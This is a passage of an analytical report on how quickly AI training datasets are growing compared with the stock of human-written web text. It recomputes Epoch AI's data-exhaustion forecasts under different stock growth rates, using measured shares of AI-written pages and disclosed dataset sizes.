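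Other researchers have measured the share of machine-written text among all pages online. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl scans through Open Pangram, a program that recognises patterns typical of AI writing. Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and program, with a second detector for English pages. They took a larger sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages, and corrected for human text that the detectors wrongly flag and machine text that they miss.

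Graphite, a marketing agency, looked only at articles and listicles. It classified 55,400 English pages dated between January 2020 and March 2026, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

| Study | Pages | Share with AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
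| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | up to 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 50% |

The shares include pages that a person wrote and a model then revised, except in Graphite's figure, which covers articles that are mainly machine-written. The revised pages contain some human text, so counting them as machine-written overstates the loss to the stock.

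Machine-written text makes up a larger share of new pages than of all pages because most of the web is older than ChatGPT. The two shares can also follow different trends, since if half of new pages are machine-written, the share among all pages keeps rising until it also reaches half. Graphite finds that mainly machine-written articles have stayed near half of new articles since early 2025. Over roughly the same period, Visokay and colleagues find that the share among all pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6.

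The estimates of 10% and 33% for English pages are only a month apart. Bestvater and colleagues report the share that the program flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for missed text and exclude pages under 500 characters. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but the true share remains uncertain by about a factor of three.

### Growth of the human-written part

When the machine-written share of web pages rises, the number of human-written pages grows more slowly than the total. If the machine-written share rises from 16 to 24% in a year, as the latest trend in Visokay and colleagues implies, the human-written share falls from 84 to 76%. The total number of pages then has to grow by almost 11% to keep the number of human-written pages constant. Bestvater and colleagues report a smaller rise for .com pages, from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 9.4% in the first half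 of 2026, which total growth of a little over 4% would offset.

If the web as a whole still grows by 0 to 10% a year, the human-written part would be changing by between −10% and +5% a year. These percentages are for pages rather than tokens, and they apply to the live web. A developer who has kept older scans of the web doesn't lose human-written pages when their owners delete them or have a model rewrite them.

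The Pew Research Center data also allow a rough estimate of growth without Epoch's proxies. If 10% of all pages are machine-written, and 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then about 29% of all pages were published after the release. If no pages had disappeared, the web would have grown by about 10% a year since then, and human-written pages would have contributed nearly 7 percentage points of that growth. If older pages disappeared at the 4.7% a year that Pew found for pages from 2013, net growth in human-written pages was only about 2% a year.

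The weakest step in the estimate is the 35% machine-written share among new pages. Only 10 to 15% of the pages have a publication date in their code, and according to the methodology of the Pew Research Center study, they are not a random subset of the web. If undated new pages are machine-written less often, then more of the web is new and growth has been faster. The estimate also depends on the detector. Combining a machine-written share of 33% among all pages with the 35% among new ones would imply that nearly the whole English web is less than four years old.

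Machine-written text is least common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues group domains by the number and importance of the links they receive. They find machine-written text on 12% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 28% in the bottom group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. About four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the two least-linked groups. If developers' quality filters remove more pages from rarely linked sites than from prominent ones, the usable part of the stock contains a smaller share of machine-written text than the web as a whole.

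## How fast training datasets grow

Estimates of the dataset growth factor, G, range from 1.7 to 3.7 a year. If the stock is frozen at 30 times the size of the largest dataset, it is exhausted after 6.4 years when G is 1.7 and after 2.6 years when G is 3.7. No plausible growth of the stock would shift the exhaustion date by that much. The projection by Villalobos and colleagues combines a historical trend with a compute-based forecast, and each gives a value for G.

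### The historical trend

For the historical method, the team plots the size of each model's training dataset against its release date, with sizes on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth appears on such a plot as a straight line:

log₁₀ D = a + b × t

The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. In 2022 the team found that language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, so they grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, well below the factor of 2.4 in the 2024 version.

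Two later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's trends page gives a factor of 3.7, and Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, reports that training datasets have tripled in size every year since 2010.

| Estimate | Models in the sample | G | OOM a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | 79 language models, 1990 to 2022 | 1.7 | 0.23 | 15.8 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | About 80 large language models, 2010 to 2024 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 9.5 months |
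| Our World in Data | Large language models, 2010 to October 2024 | 3.0 | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| Epoch AI, trends page | About 200 language models, 2010 to August 2025 | 3.7 | 0.57 | 6.4 months |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the spread. The uncertainty interval around the 2022 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.1 a year, and the 95% interval around the 2024 estimate runs from 1.9 to 3.0. The two intervals barely overlap, and 3.7 lies outside both.

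### Why the estimates differ

The estimate probably rose from 1.7 to 2.4 because the two samples cover different periods. Datasets seem to have grown more slowly before about 2014, and the 2022 sample goes back to 1990. The 2024 version starts in 2010, so it leaves out two decades of that slower growth. It also adds 2023 and early 2024, when the largest disclosed datasets grew unusually fast.

Both estimates start in 2010 and end within about a year of each other, so the period can't explain the rise from 2.4 to 3.7. But they include different models. Villalobos and colleagues selected large language models, while the list on the trends page also contains many small research models. Ten of the list's 16 models from 2017 used 2 million words or fewer, often from standard test collections. Such small datasets later disappeared from the list, and the smallest dataset from 2024 has 1.5 trillion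 words or tokens.

The typical dataset on the list has therefore grown much faster than the largest one, as the next table shows. The growth factors are calculated from Epoch AI's entries for the two years.

| Dataset | 2017 | 2024 | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 million | 7.6 trillion | 8.7 |
| Largest | 130 billion | 18 trillion | 2.0 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the dataset sizes on the list has a slope of about 0.56 OOM a year, which reproduces the published growth factor of 3.7. That factor describes the average notable model fairly well. But the exhaustion date depends on the largest dataset, and 3.7 is too high for its growth because part of that figure reflects the disappearance of small datasets.

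Repeated passes don't explain the differences, since Epoch AI's database counts distinct data. Meta trained LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens but repeated some sources, so Epoch reduced the dataset size to 1.34 trillion in its table of training tokens per parameter. Epoch can only make this correction when developers describe their training in detail. For Alibaba's Qwen-72B, it assumed a single pass. If developers now repeat more of their data than they used to and don't report it, the trend overstates the growth in distinct text.

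The trends page also mixes units. It lists word counts for Databricks' DBRX (9 trillion words, or 12 trillion tokens) and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-180B (2.6 trillion words, or 3.5 trillion tokens), but token counts for Llama 3 and most later models. Switching from words to tokens inflates growth by a third in total, or only about 2% a year over 15 years.

Dataset growth after 2022 can test the estimates. The largest language datasets held about 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens, in October 2022, according to the first version of the paper. Two and a half years later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which implies growth of about 2.9 times a year. Growth of 1.7 times a year would have given only about 9 trillion tokens by then, while 2.4 times a year would have given 22 trillion and 3.7 times a year 66 trillion.

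That period is short and happens to end with a record. From 2017 to 2024, the largest dataset grew by a factor of only 2.0 a year. A range of 2 to 3 for G fits both periods, and the 2024 estimate of 2.4 is near the middle.

### From computation to data

The second method starts from training computation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its database, explains the usual rule for counting operations. When a model reads a token, it performs about two operations per parameter. Adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes six in total. For a model with N parameters and one pass over D tokens, training therefore takes

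C = 6 × N × D

operations. At the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, N is D / 20. Substituting this gives C = 6 × D² / 20, and solving for D gives the formula that Villalobos and colleagues use:

D = √(20 × C / 6)

According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying by 20, dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives 41 trillion tokens, which corresponds to a model with about 2 trillion parameters. xAI may have chosen quite different model and dataset sizes.

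Epoch estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. Taking square roots gives a G of 2.2 for compute-optimal training, with a range from 2.0 to 2.4.

This range is close to the historical trend of 2.4, and Villalobos and colleagues find that their two projections nearly match until about 2030. After that, the compute-based projection slows because developers run into limits on electricity, chip production and money. It also has a wide uncertainty range, since some of its scenarios allow spending on computation to rise to 1% of the world economy.

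The agreement between the methods is partly a coincidence. During the period the historical trend covers, developers changed the amount of data per parameter as well as the amount of computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and a dataset of about 370 billion words on Epoch's list. Two years later, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, the model that established the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, on 1.4 trillion tokens with only 70 billion parameters. Such a change raises the historical growth rate, but developers can't repeat it once they follow the rule.

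### Overtraining

Most developers now go beyond 20 tokens per parameter. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, the formula becomes

D = √(r × C / 6)

At a fixed C, raising r fivefold makes the dataset √5 times as large and the model √5 times smaller.

Meta, for example, trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is 214 per parameter, almost 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. Under the six-operations rule, the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With the same computation, Meta could have trained a compute-optimal model with about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. That model would have been somewhat better, but it would have needed more than three times as much computation to run.

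The computation needed to run a model matters because people use a successful model for far more text than it was trained on. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so generating I tokens takes about 2 × N × I operations. This equals the training computation when I is three times D. Llama 3 would reach that point after generating 45 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues model a developer who has to divide a fixed budget C₀ between training and use:

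6ND + 2NI = C₀

The developer chooses the model size, dataset size and price per token that maximize profit. Customers buy more tokens when the model is better or the price is lower. If demand depends only weakly on price, the most profitable choice is close to compute-optimal training. If it depends more strongly on price, the developer overtrains by about a factor of five. If customers are more sensitive to both price and quality, overtraining increases with the budget and reaches a factor of about 100 at 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

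The team picked these sensitivities to cover a range of outcomes and did not estimate them from sales. They consider a factor of five reasonable. They also expect the largest models to be less overtrained than smaller ones, because overtraining wastes more money when the training run is expensive.

The Llama 3 family fits this expectation. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so their ratios of tokens to parameters were roughly 94, 11 and 2 times the compute-optimal ratio. The company evidently assembled one dataset and trained all three models on it. How much each model was overtrained therefore depended on its size, and for small models the degree of overtraining is a poor measure of how much text the developer had to collect.

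An increase in tokens per parameter raises G only while the ratio keeps rising, since a single increase enlarges datasets once and leaves G unchanged afterwards. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that the ratio in open-weight models, which anyone can download, had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models used 20 times the compute-optimal ratio. If the ratio kept growing at that rate while training computation grew fivefold a year, G would be the square root of 5 × 3.1, or about 3.9.

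But the ratio also rises when models get smaller. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 for each of its 37 billion active parameters. That is 20 times Chinchilla's ratio 33 months earlier, because the dataset was 10.6 times as large and the number of active parameters had fallen by a factor of 1.9. The ratio grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, close to Epoch's figure, while the dataset grew by a factor of 2.4.

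It is also unclear how overtrained a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 is. It was trained on only 22 tokens for each of its 671 billion total parameters, close to the compute-optimal ratio of 20. But that ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so we can't use it to decide whether to count total or active parameters in a mixture of experts.

### The record of disclosed datasets

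A trend line that starts at 10 trillion tokens at the beginning of 2024 and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year reaches about 140 trillion at the start of 2027. The table compares this line with the dataset sizes that developers disclosed, in trillions of tokens. The sizes come from Epoch AI's list and its table of tokens per parameter.

| Model | Developer | Release | Dataset | Trend line at that date |
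|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 | 24 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 | 38 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | 40 |

The forecast is about the largest dataset at any time, so DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 don't count against it. The largest datasets kept up with the trend until April 2025, and Qwen3's was slightly ahead of it.

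No disclosed dataset in the table from the following summer is larger than Qwen3's. But three months without a new record are weak evidence of a slowdown, because the record size grows unevenly. In the year before Llama 4, the largest disclosed dataset grew only from 15 to 18 trillion tokens, and then it doubled within a month.

Epoch's list ends in August 2025. To stay on the trend line, the largest dataset would have needed to reach about 110 trillion tokens by October 2026, three times the size of Qwen3's 36 trillion. If no developer had used more than 36 trillion by then, growth since the start of 2024 would have averaged only 1.6 times a year.

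Some of the recent growth came from companies catching up. Alibaba's training dataset grew almost sixfold a year, from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen-72B in November 2023 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025. It could grow that fast because it started out much smaller than the largest datasets of the time. Now that Alibaba has the largest disclosed dataset, further growth requires text that other developers haven't already shown how to collect.

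The totals may also include material that doesn't come from the stock of human-written text. Llama 4 processes images as well as text, so its 30 trillion tokens may not all be text. Developers can also add text generated by other models. If the share of such material is rising, the amount of text that datasets draw from the public stock is growing more slowly than their total size.

### The 150 trillion entry for gpt-oss-120b

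The largest entry on Epoch AI's list, omitted from the table above, is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI lists its training dataset at 150 trillion tokens, which would be more than four times the size of Qwen3's. The trend line doesn't reach 150 trillion tokens until early 2027.

OpenAI never published the number of training tokens. In its safety documentation, it gives only "trillions of tokens" and 2.1 million hours of computing on H100 chips, and in the model card it lists 5.13 billion active parameters. Epoch lists the training computation as 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing that by six times the number of active parameters gives 159 trillion tokens, so the entry looks like an estimate based on the same rule.

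The estimate depends heavily on how efficiently OpenAI used its chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of the maximum. At those rates, 2.1 million H100-hours would be enough to train on 74 to 123 trillion tokens with 16-bit numbers, or 147 to 246 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

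More importantly, the calculation gives the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats. If OpenAI made four passes over its data, 150 trillion processed tokens would mean a dataset of 37.5 trillion, about the size of Qwen3's.

Epoch's figure for the smaller model in the same release makes it more likely that the larger model was trained on repeated data. OpenAI describes a single dataset for both models, but Epoch lists 23 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-20b and 150 trillion for the larger model. Either the smaller model was trained on only part of the dataset, or the larger one was trained on much of it several times. The 150 trillion figure is therefore good evidence of a very long training run, but not of a dataset that size.

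A similar calculation explains Epoch AI's figure of 29 trillion tokens processed by Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, almost twice as many as for Llama 3. But Epoch AI leaves the model's dataset size blank.

### Undisclosed datasets

Several of the best-known developers don't publish the size of their datasets, so Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of their trend. They estimated that each model took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would correspond to 13 trillion tokens under compute-optimal training. They concluded that the two models' datasets were probably within a factor of ten of the largest disclosed ones.

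Epoch AI's list gives a lower figure for GPT-4, 4.9 trillion tokens, and estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The compute-optimal formula gives 8.4 trillion tokens for that much computation. Estimates for GPT-4 range from 4.9 to 13 trillion tokens, a factor of 2.7, which is more than a year of growth at the historical rate. Epoch's guide to estimation uses GPT-4 as an example of "speculative" confidence, the lowest level, because the entry relies on secondhand reports. At that level, the 90% interval for an entry's least certain value runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate.

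The estimate of Grok 4's training tokens depends on how much xAI overtrained it. Compute-optimal training would have taken 41 trillion tokens, close to the trend line's 38 trillion for July 2025, when xAI released the model. Fivefold overtraining would have taken 91 trillion, and overtraining it as much as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would have taken 133 trillion. Some of those tokens could be repeats. The largest disclosed dataset is therefore a lower limit on the largest dataset used, which could be two or three times bigger.

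An undisclosed dataset three times the size of the largest known one would bring exhaustion forward by 15 months at G = 2.4. It wouldn't change the growth rate unless the ratio of undisclosed to disclosed dataset sizes were changing.

### Signs of slower growth

Trends in computation give some reason to expect datasets to grow more slowly. OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training computation for each new numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI. With compute-optimal training, each generation would then need ten times as much data as the last. GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in computation, and Epoch writes that the growth of training computation has slowed. It expects growth to return to the earlier trend, partly because companies have kept building data centres, but the return may not last long.

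The supply of chips also grows less than fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew at the same rate, compute-optimal datasets would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year, the square root of 2.5. Developers can increase training compute faster than this for a while by training for longer or by giving a single run a larger share of their chips. They would have to double that share every year to sustain fivefold growth in compute through the share alone.

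A fall in G from 2.4 to 1.6 would push the exhaustion date back by several years.

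## Published projections recomputed with different stock growth

The best-known exhaustion dates come from Epoch AI, which published them in the 2022 and 2024 versions of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues and in two broader analyses of how far AI training can grow by 2030. Epoch used probabilistic models that take ranges of inputs and produce ranges of dates. The recomputed dates below come from simplified versions of those models, with one central value for each input in the formula for the exhaustion date. They show how far a date moves when the stock grows faster or slower, but they don't always match the published date.

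### The 2022 forecasts

The 2022 version contains separate forecasts for high-quality text and for all text. The stock of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, came to about 9 trillion words. The stock of all text came to about 741 trillion words, the aggregate of the team's five models. The largest training dataset in October 2022 held about 2 trillion words, so the high-quality stock was 4.5 times as large as the dataset and the total stock was 370 times as large.

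The team projected dataset size in two ways, once from the historical trend and once from the amount of computation that developers could afford. It had not yet combined the two projections, so it published four exhaustion dates. The table gives their medians and 90% intervals in decimal years (2024.5 is the middle of 2024).

| Stock | Historical trend | Limited by computation |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
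| All text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

The team concluded that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and all text between 2030 and 2050.

The next table shows the formula's results for the same stocks, to isolate the effect of stock growth. Datasets start at 2 trillion words in October 2022 and double every 15.8 months, the historical trend the team found.

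| Stock | Stock growth a year | Wait in years | Exhaustion date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 0% (frozen) | 2.9 | 2025.7 | none |
| High-quality text | 4% | 3.1 | 2025.9 | 3 months |
| High-quality text | 5% | 3.1 | 2025.9 | 3 to 4 months |
| All text | 0% (frozen) | 11.2 | 2034.0 | none |
| All text | 6.4% | 12.7 | 2035.5 | 1.5 years |
| All text | 7.15% | 12.9 | 2035.7 | 1.7 years |
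| All text | 17.5% | 16.2 | 2039.0 | 5.0 years |

The growth rates are the team's own: its range for high-quality text, and its median and 90% interval for all text.

Growth at the median rate delays the exhaustion of all text by 1.7 years, more than six times the delay for high-quality text. Most of this difference arises because all text takes longer to run out, which multiplies the delay by about four. Its faster growth multiplies the delay by less than two. If high-quality text also grew by 7.15% a year, its delay would be only five months. If all text grew by 4.5%, its delay would be about a year.

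The simplified dates are later than the published medians by about a year and a half for high-quality text and about three years for all text. But the published dates lead to a similar conclusion about stock growth. The median of 2032.4 is 9.6 years after October 2022. At the historical growth rate of datasets, 7.15% stock growth would account for 1.3 of those years.

Stock growth matters more in the projection limited by computation, because datasets grow more slowly there. They would have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year on average to reach the stock of all text in 2040.5. At that rate, stock growth of 7.15% would delay exhaustion by three years. The true delay would be somewhat longer, because dataset growth slows over time in this projection and is slowest near the end.

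The five-year delay at 17.5% growth in the table above is unlikely, because the stock would have to grow at that rate for 16 years, to almost 14 times its size, and the team expected growth to slow. The top of the interval is also close to the team's 16.7% growth figure for Common Crawl, which is an archive rather than the web itself.

### The mixture in the 2024 forecast

In the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues replaced the two stocks with a single effective stock of filtered web text. It was about 30 times as large as the largest dataset, so the wait for it falls between the two waits of 2022. They also combined the two projections of dataset size into one, with equal weight on each:

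F(x) = ½ × F_H(x) + ½ × F_C(x)

For a given year, F(x) is the probability that the largest dataset holds at most x tokens. F_H is that probability under the historical trend, and F_C is the same probability under the projection based on computation.

Suppose that, for some future year, the historical trend gives a 90% chance that the largest dataset exceeds the stock, and the computation-based projection gives a 60% chance. The mixture gives the average, 75%. Averaging the probabilities is different from averaging the dataset sizes. If one projection were 500 trillion tokens and the other 5,000 trillion, the average size would be 2,750 trillion, which neither method predicts. The mixture instead gives each projection a probability of one half.

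The team preferred a mixture because the historical trend, though simpler, seems to conflict with reasonable assumptions about how fast computation can grow. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, the trend reaches about 1,900 trillion in 2030. Developers may not have enough computation to train on that much text, even if it exists.

The choice of weights has little effect on the median date of 2028. The two projections nearly match until about 2030, and by then both have passed the central estimate of the stock. The weights matter more for the late end of the range, because only the computation-based projection slows after 2030.

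The formula reproduces the 2024 forecasts better than those of 2022. In the next table, the dataset starts at 10 trillion tokens at the beginning of 2024 and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, while the effective stock starts at 300 trillion tokens. The published dates for overtrained models come from Epoch AI's summary of the paper.

| How developers train | Published date | Frozen stock | 5% growth | 10% growth |
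|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 2028 | 2027.9 | 2028.1 | 2028.4 |
| Overtrained by a factor of 5 | 2027 | 2027.0 | 2027.1 | 2027.3 |
| Overtrained by a factor of 100 | 2025 | 2025.3 | 2025.3 | 2025.4 |

Overtraining exhausts the stock sooner, so it has less time to grow. Stock growth of 10% a year delays exhaustion by almost six months if training is compute-optimal, but only by about eight weeks if developers overtrain by a factor of 100.

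Stock growth delays exhaustion more when exhaustion comes later, because the stock has longer to grow. The published 80% interval ends in 2032, eight years after the starting date. If datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year and exhaustion came in 2032, perhaps because the stock was much larger than expected, 10% annual growth in the stock would account for about 0.9 of those eight years. If exhaustion came that late because datasets grew more slowly, at the low end of the team's interval, stock growth would account for 1.2 years.

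### The footnote on 20% growth

Villalobos and colleagues had little direct evidence for their range of 0 to 10% annual growth in the stock of text, so they needed to show that an error in it would matter little. In footnote 14, they equate the difference between 10% and 20% annual growth over ten years with about one year of dataset growth.

Ten years of 10% annual growth multiply the stock by 2.59, and ten years of 20% growth multiply it by 6.19. The second result is 2.39 times the first, a difference of 0.38 orders of magnitude, which matches the median growth rate of datasets almost exactly.

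The team uses this example to conclude that results are not very sensitive to growth within the paper's range, although the example tests a rate outside it. The conclusion still follows, because going from no growth to 10% growth adds 0.41 orders of magnitude over ten years, slightly more than going from 10% to 20%.

The team's case is stronger than the ten-year period suggests. Over the four years of its median forecast, growth of 20% a year instead of 10% adds only 0.15 orders of magnitude to the stock.

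If the wait really lasted ten years, however, the footnote would understate the delay, because the stock keeps growing while datasets make up the extra distance. A wait of ten years at 10% growth would become 11.3 years at 20%, a delay of about 15 months instead of one year. Dataset growth might also slow in the meantime, since ten years from 2024 extends well past 2030, when growth slows in the computation-based half of the team's projection. If datasets were then growing half as fast, making up 0.38 OOM would take at least two years.

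The footnote is therefore a sound defence of the 2028 date but a weaker one for forecasts that reach into the 2030s.

### Which inputs move the 2024 date

The table below shows which input a forecaster should measure better to get a more precise date. It changes one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. These are an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, growing 5% a year, and a largest training dataset of 10 trillion tokens, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. With all inputs at their central values, exhaustion comes in early 2028.

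| Input | Range | Exhaustion date | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective stock in 2024 | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | 2026.8 to 2029.6 | 2.8 |
| Dataset growth factor, G | 3.0 to 1.9 a year | 2027.2 to 2029.9 | 2.7 |
| Overtraining | factor of 5 to none | 2027.1 to 2028.1 | 1.0 |
| Largest dataset in 2024 | 15 to 10 trillion tokens | 2027.6 to 2028.1 | 0.5 |
| Stock growth rate, g | 0 to 10% a year | 2027.9 to 2028.4 | 0.5 |

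The ranges for the stock, G and g are Epoch's published intervals. The other two rows use values from the paper, including Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, but Epoch did not present them as intervals.

The size of the stock and the growth rate of datasets (G) affect the exhaustion date about equally, and each moves it more than five times as far as the growth rate of the stock (g) does. Both growth rates affect the date by changing how fast the gap between datasets and the stock closes. Varying G across its interval changes that speed from 0.25 to 0.46 OOM a year, while varying g across its own changes it only from 0.38 to 0.34.

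The difference looks even larger in terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors in the inputs are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the date. The interval for the stock covers 90% of the probability, and the intervals for G and g cover 95%. Treating all three as roughly bell-shaped gives the following standard deviations and shares:

| Input | Standard deviation of the date | Share of the variance |
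|---|---|---|
| Effective stock | 0.85 years | 59% |
| Dataset growth factor | 0.69 years | 40% |
| Stock growth rate | 0.12 years | 1% |

With all three inputs uncertain, the projected exhaustion date has a standard deviation of 1.10 years. Knowing the exact growth rate of the stock would reduce that by only two or three days, while knowing the exact size of the stock would reduce it to about 0.7 years. A better count of today's usable text would therefore help forecasters far more than a better estimate of how fast people add to it.

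This calculation leaves out much of the uncertainty in the published forecast. It implies an 80% interval a little under three years wide, while Epoch's published interval spans six years. The difference probably comes from the wide range of scenarios in the computation-based projection. With the wider interval, g would account for about 0.3% of the variance. That is probably too low, because g has more influence in the scenarios where datasets grow slowly.

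The ranking doesn't depend on the exact limits of the range for g. For stock growth to account for even a tenth of the variance in the simplified model, its range would have to run from 0 to about 27% a year.

### The analysis of scaling to 2030

In August 2024, two months after the revised paper, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. It examines whether electricity, chips, data or delays inside the computing hardware will stop training computation from growing fourfold a year. Epoch says in a note that the text stock grows by about 7% a year and will be 50% larger by the end of the decade, but leaves this growth out of the discussion because it considers the effect small.

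The two figures agree, since six years of 7% growth multiply the stock by 1.50. Epoch attributes the growth to increases in population and in the share of people online, which suggests the 7% comes from its model of internet users. In that model, the stock's growth falls from about 8% in 2024 to 6% in 2030.

Under compute-optimal training, using 50% more text requires 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the computation. If computation grows fourfold a year, developers reach that level after log 2.25 / log 4 = 0.58 years, so the additional text delays exhaustion by about seven months.

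The effect on Epoch's "data wall" is slightly smaller because the wall arrives before the end of 2030. If the stock stays at 500 trillion tokens and the gap is about 30-fold, the wall arrives 4.9 years after August 2024, in mid-2029. Annual stock growth of 7% delays it to early 2030, and 10% delays it to that spring.

Those few months fall at the end of the period Epoch studied. Epoch concludes that developers will probably be able to carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade. Compute-optimal training at that scale takes about 820 trillion tokens. If the stock stayed at 500 trillion tokens, developers would be limited to about 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations. If ordinary growth raised it to 750 trillion, the limit would be 1.7 × 10²⁹, close to the run Epoch considers feasible. Ordinary growth would therefore supply about four-fifths of the missing text. But this assumes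 the stock is exactly 500 trillion tokens, and Epoch's estimates range from 100 trillion for text already in archives such as Common Crawl to 3,000 trillion with private data.

The analysis's opening summary gives the amount of unique text on the indexed web as about "500T words". "Words" is almost certainly a slip, because the data section gives the same number in tokens and the 2024 paper estimates 510 trillion tokens. At about 0.8 words per token, 500 trillion words would be 625 trillion tokens. Using that larger figure would postpone the projected data wall by almost four months, more than half the delay from 7% stock growth.

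Epoch expects more from images, video and audio, which, according to the summary, could plausibly triple the data available for training. Epoch estimates that the internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and assumes that each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text. That makes 220 trillion tokens each for images and video, which Epoch rounds to 400 trillion in total. It adds 50 to 100 trillion tokens for audio.

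With these central values, images and video together contribute as much as text, which doubles the stock of 500 trillion tokens. Epoch also writes that each might contribute as much as text, which would triple the stock, but its central values don't support this. Tripling would require each image or second of video to be worth almost 50 tokens, which is quite possible given Epoch's range of 2 to 290.

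| Change in the stock | Factor | Additional computation it supports | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text grows 7% a year until 2030 | 1.5 | 2.25 times | 0.6 years |
| Images, video and audio, central values | 2 | 4 times | 1.0 years |
| Images, video and audio, tripling | 3 | 9 times | 1.6 years |
| From the low to the high end of Epoch's range | 50 | 2,500 times | 5.6 years |

The last row refers to Epoch's 80% interval for all usable data in 2030, from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The interval reflects uncertainty about quality, repeated passes and the value of images, as well as the amount of text.

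To show how the high end could come about, Epoch starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video. It assumes that the total doubles by 2030, that 80% is removed as low quality, and that models train on the rest ten times. Doubling in six years requires growth of about 12% a year, which is faster than the 2024 paper's range for text. That doubling would allow only one more year of growth in training computation, while the other assumptions in the example would allow more than four.

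Mixture-of-experts models could bring the data wall closer. They need less computation to train on a given amount of text, and Epoch suggests that they could exhaust the stock with a tenth of the computation or less. If training computation grows fourfold a year, a tenfold reduction would bring exhaustion 1.7 years earlier, about three times as long as the growth of text delays it. Epoch left this effect out because researchers do not yet understand how much data these models need.

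### The 2025 report on AI in 2030

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, updated the comparison. It estimates that datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 a year and that the stock of human-written public text is between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens. On these trends, training runs could use the entire stock before 2030, especially if developers overtrain their models. The chapter on data doesn't give a growth rate for the stock.

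The recalculation below supplies one. It starts from the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3 in April 2025.

| Effective stock in 2025 | Frozen stock | 5% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2026.3 | 2026.4 | 2026.4 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2027.4 | 2027.5 | 2027.7 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 2028.6 | 2028.8 | 2029.0 |

All nine dates are before 2030, so Epoch's conclusion holds with or without growth. For the middle estimate of the stock, 10% growth now delays exhaustion by less than three months, half the delay in the 2024 forecast. The delay is shorter because the largest disclosed dataset has grown from 10 to 36 trillion tokens since then, which reduced the ratio of the stock to that dataset from 30 to about 8.

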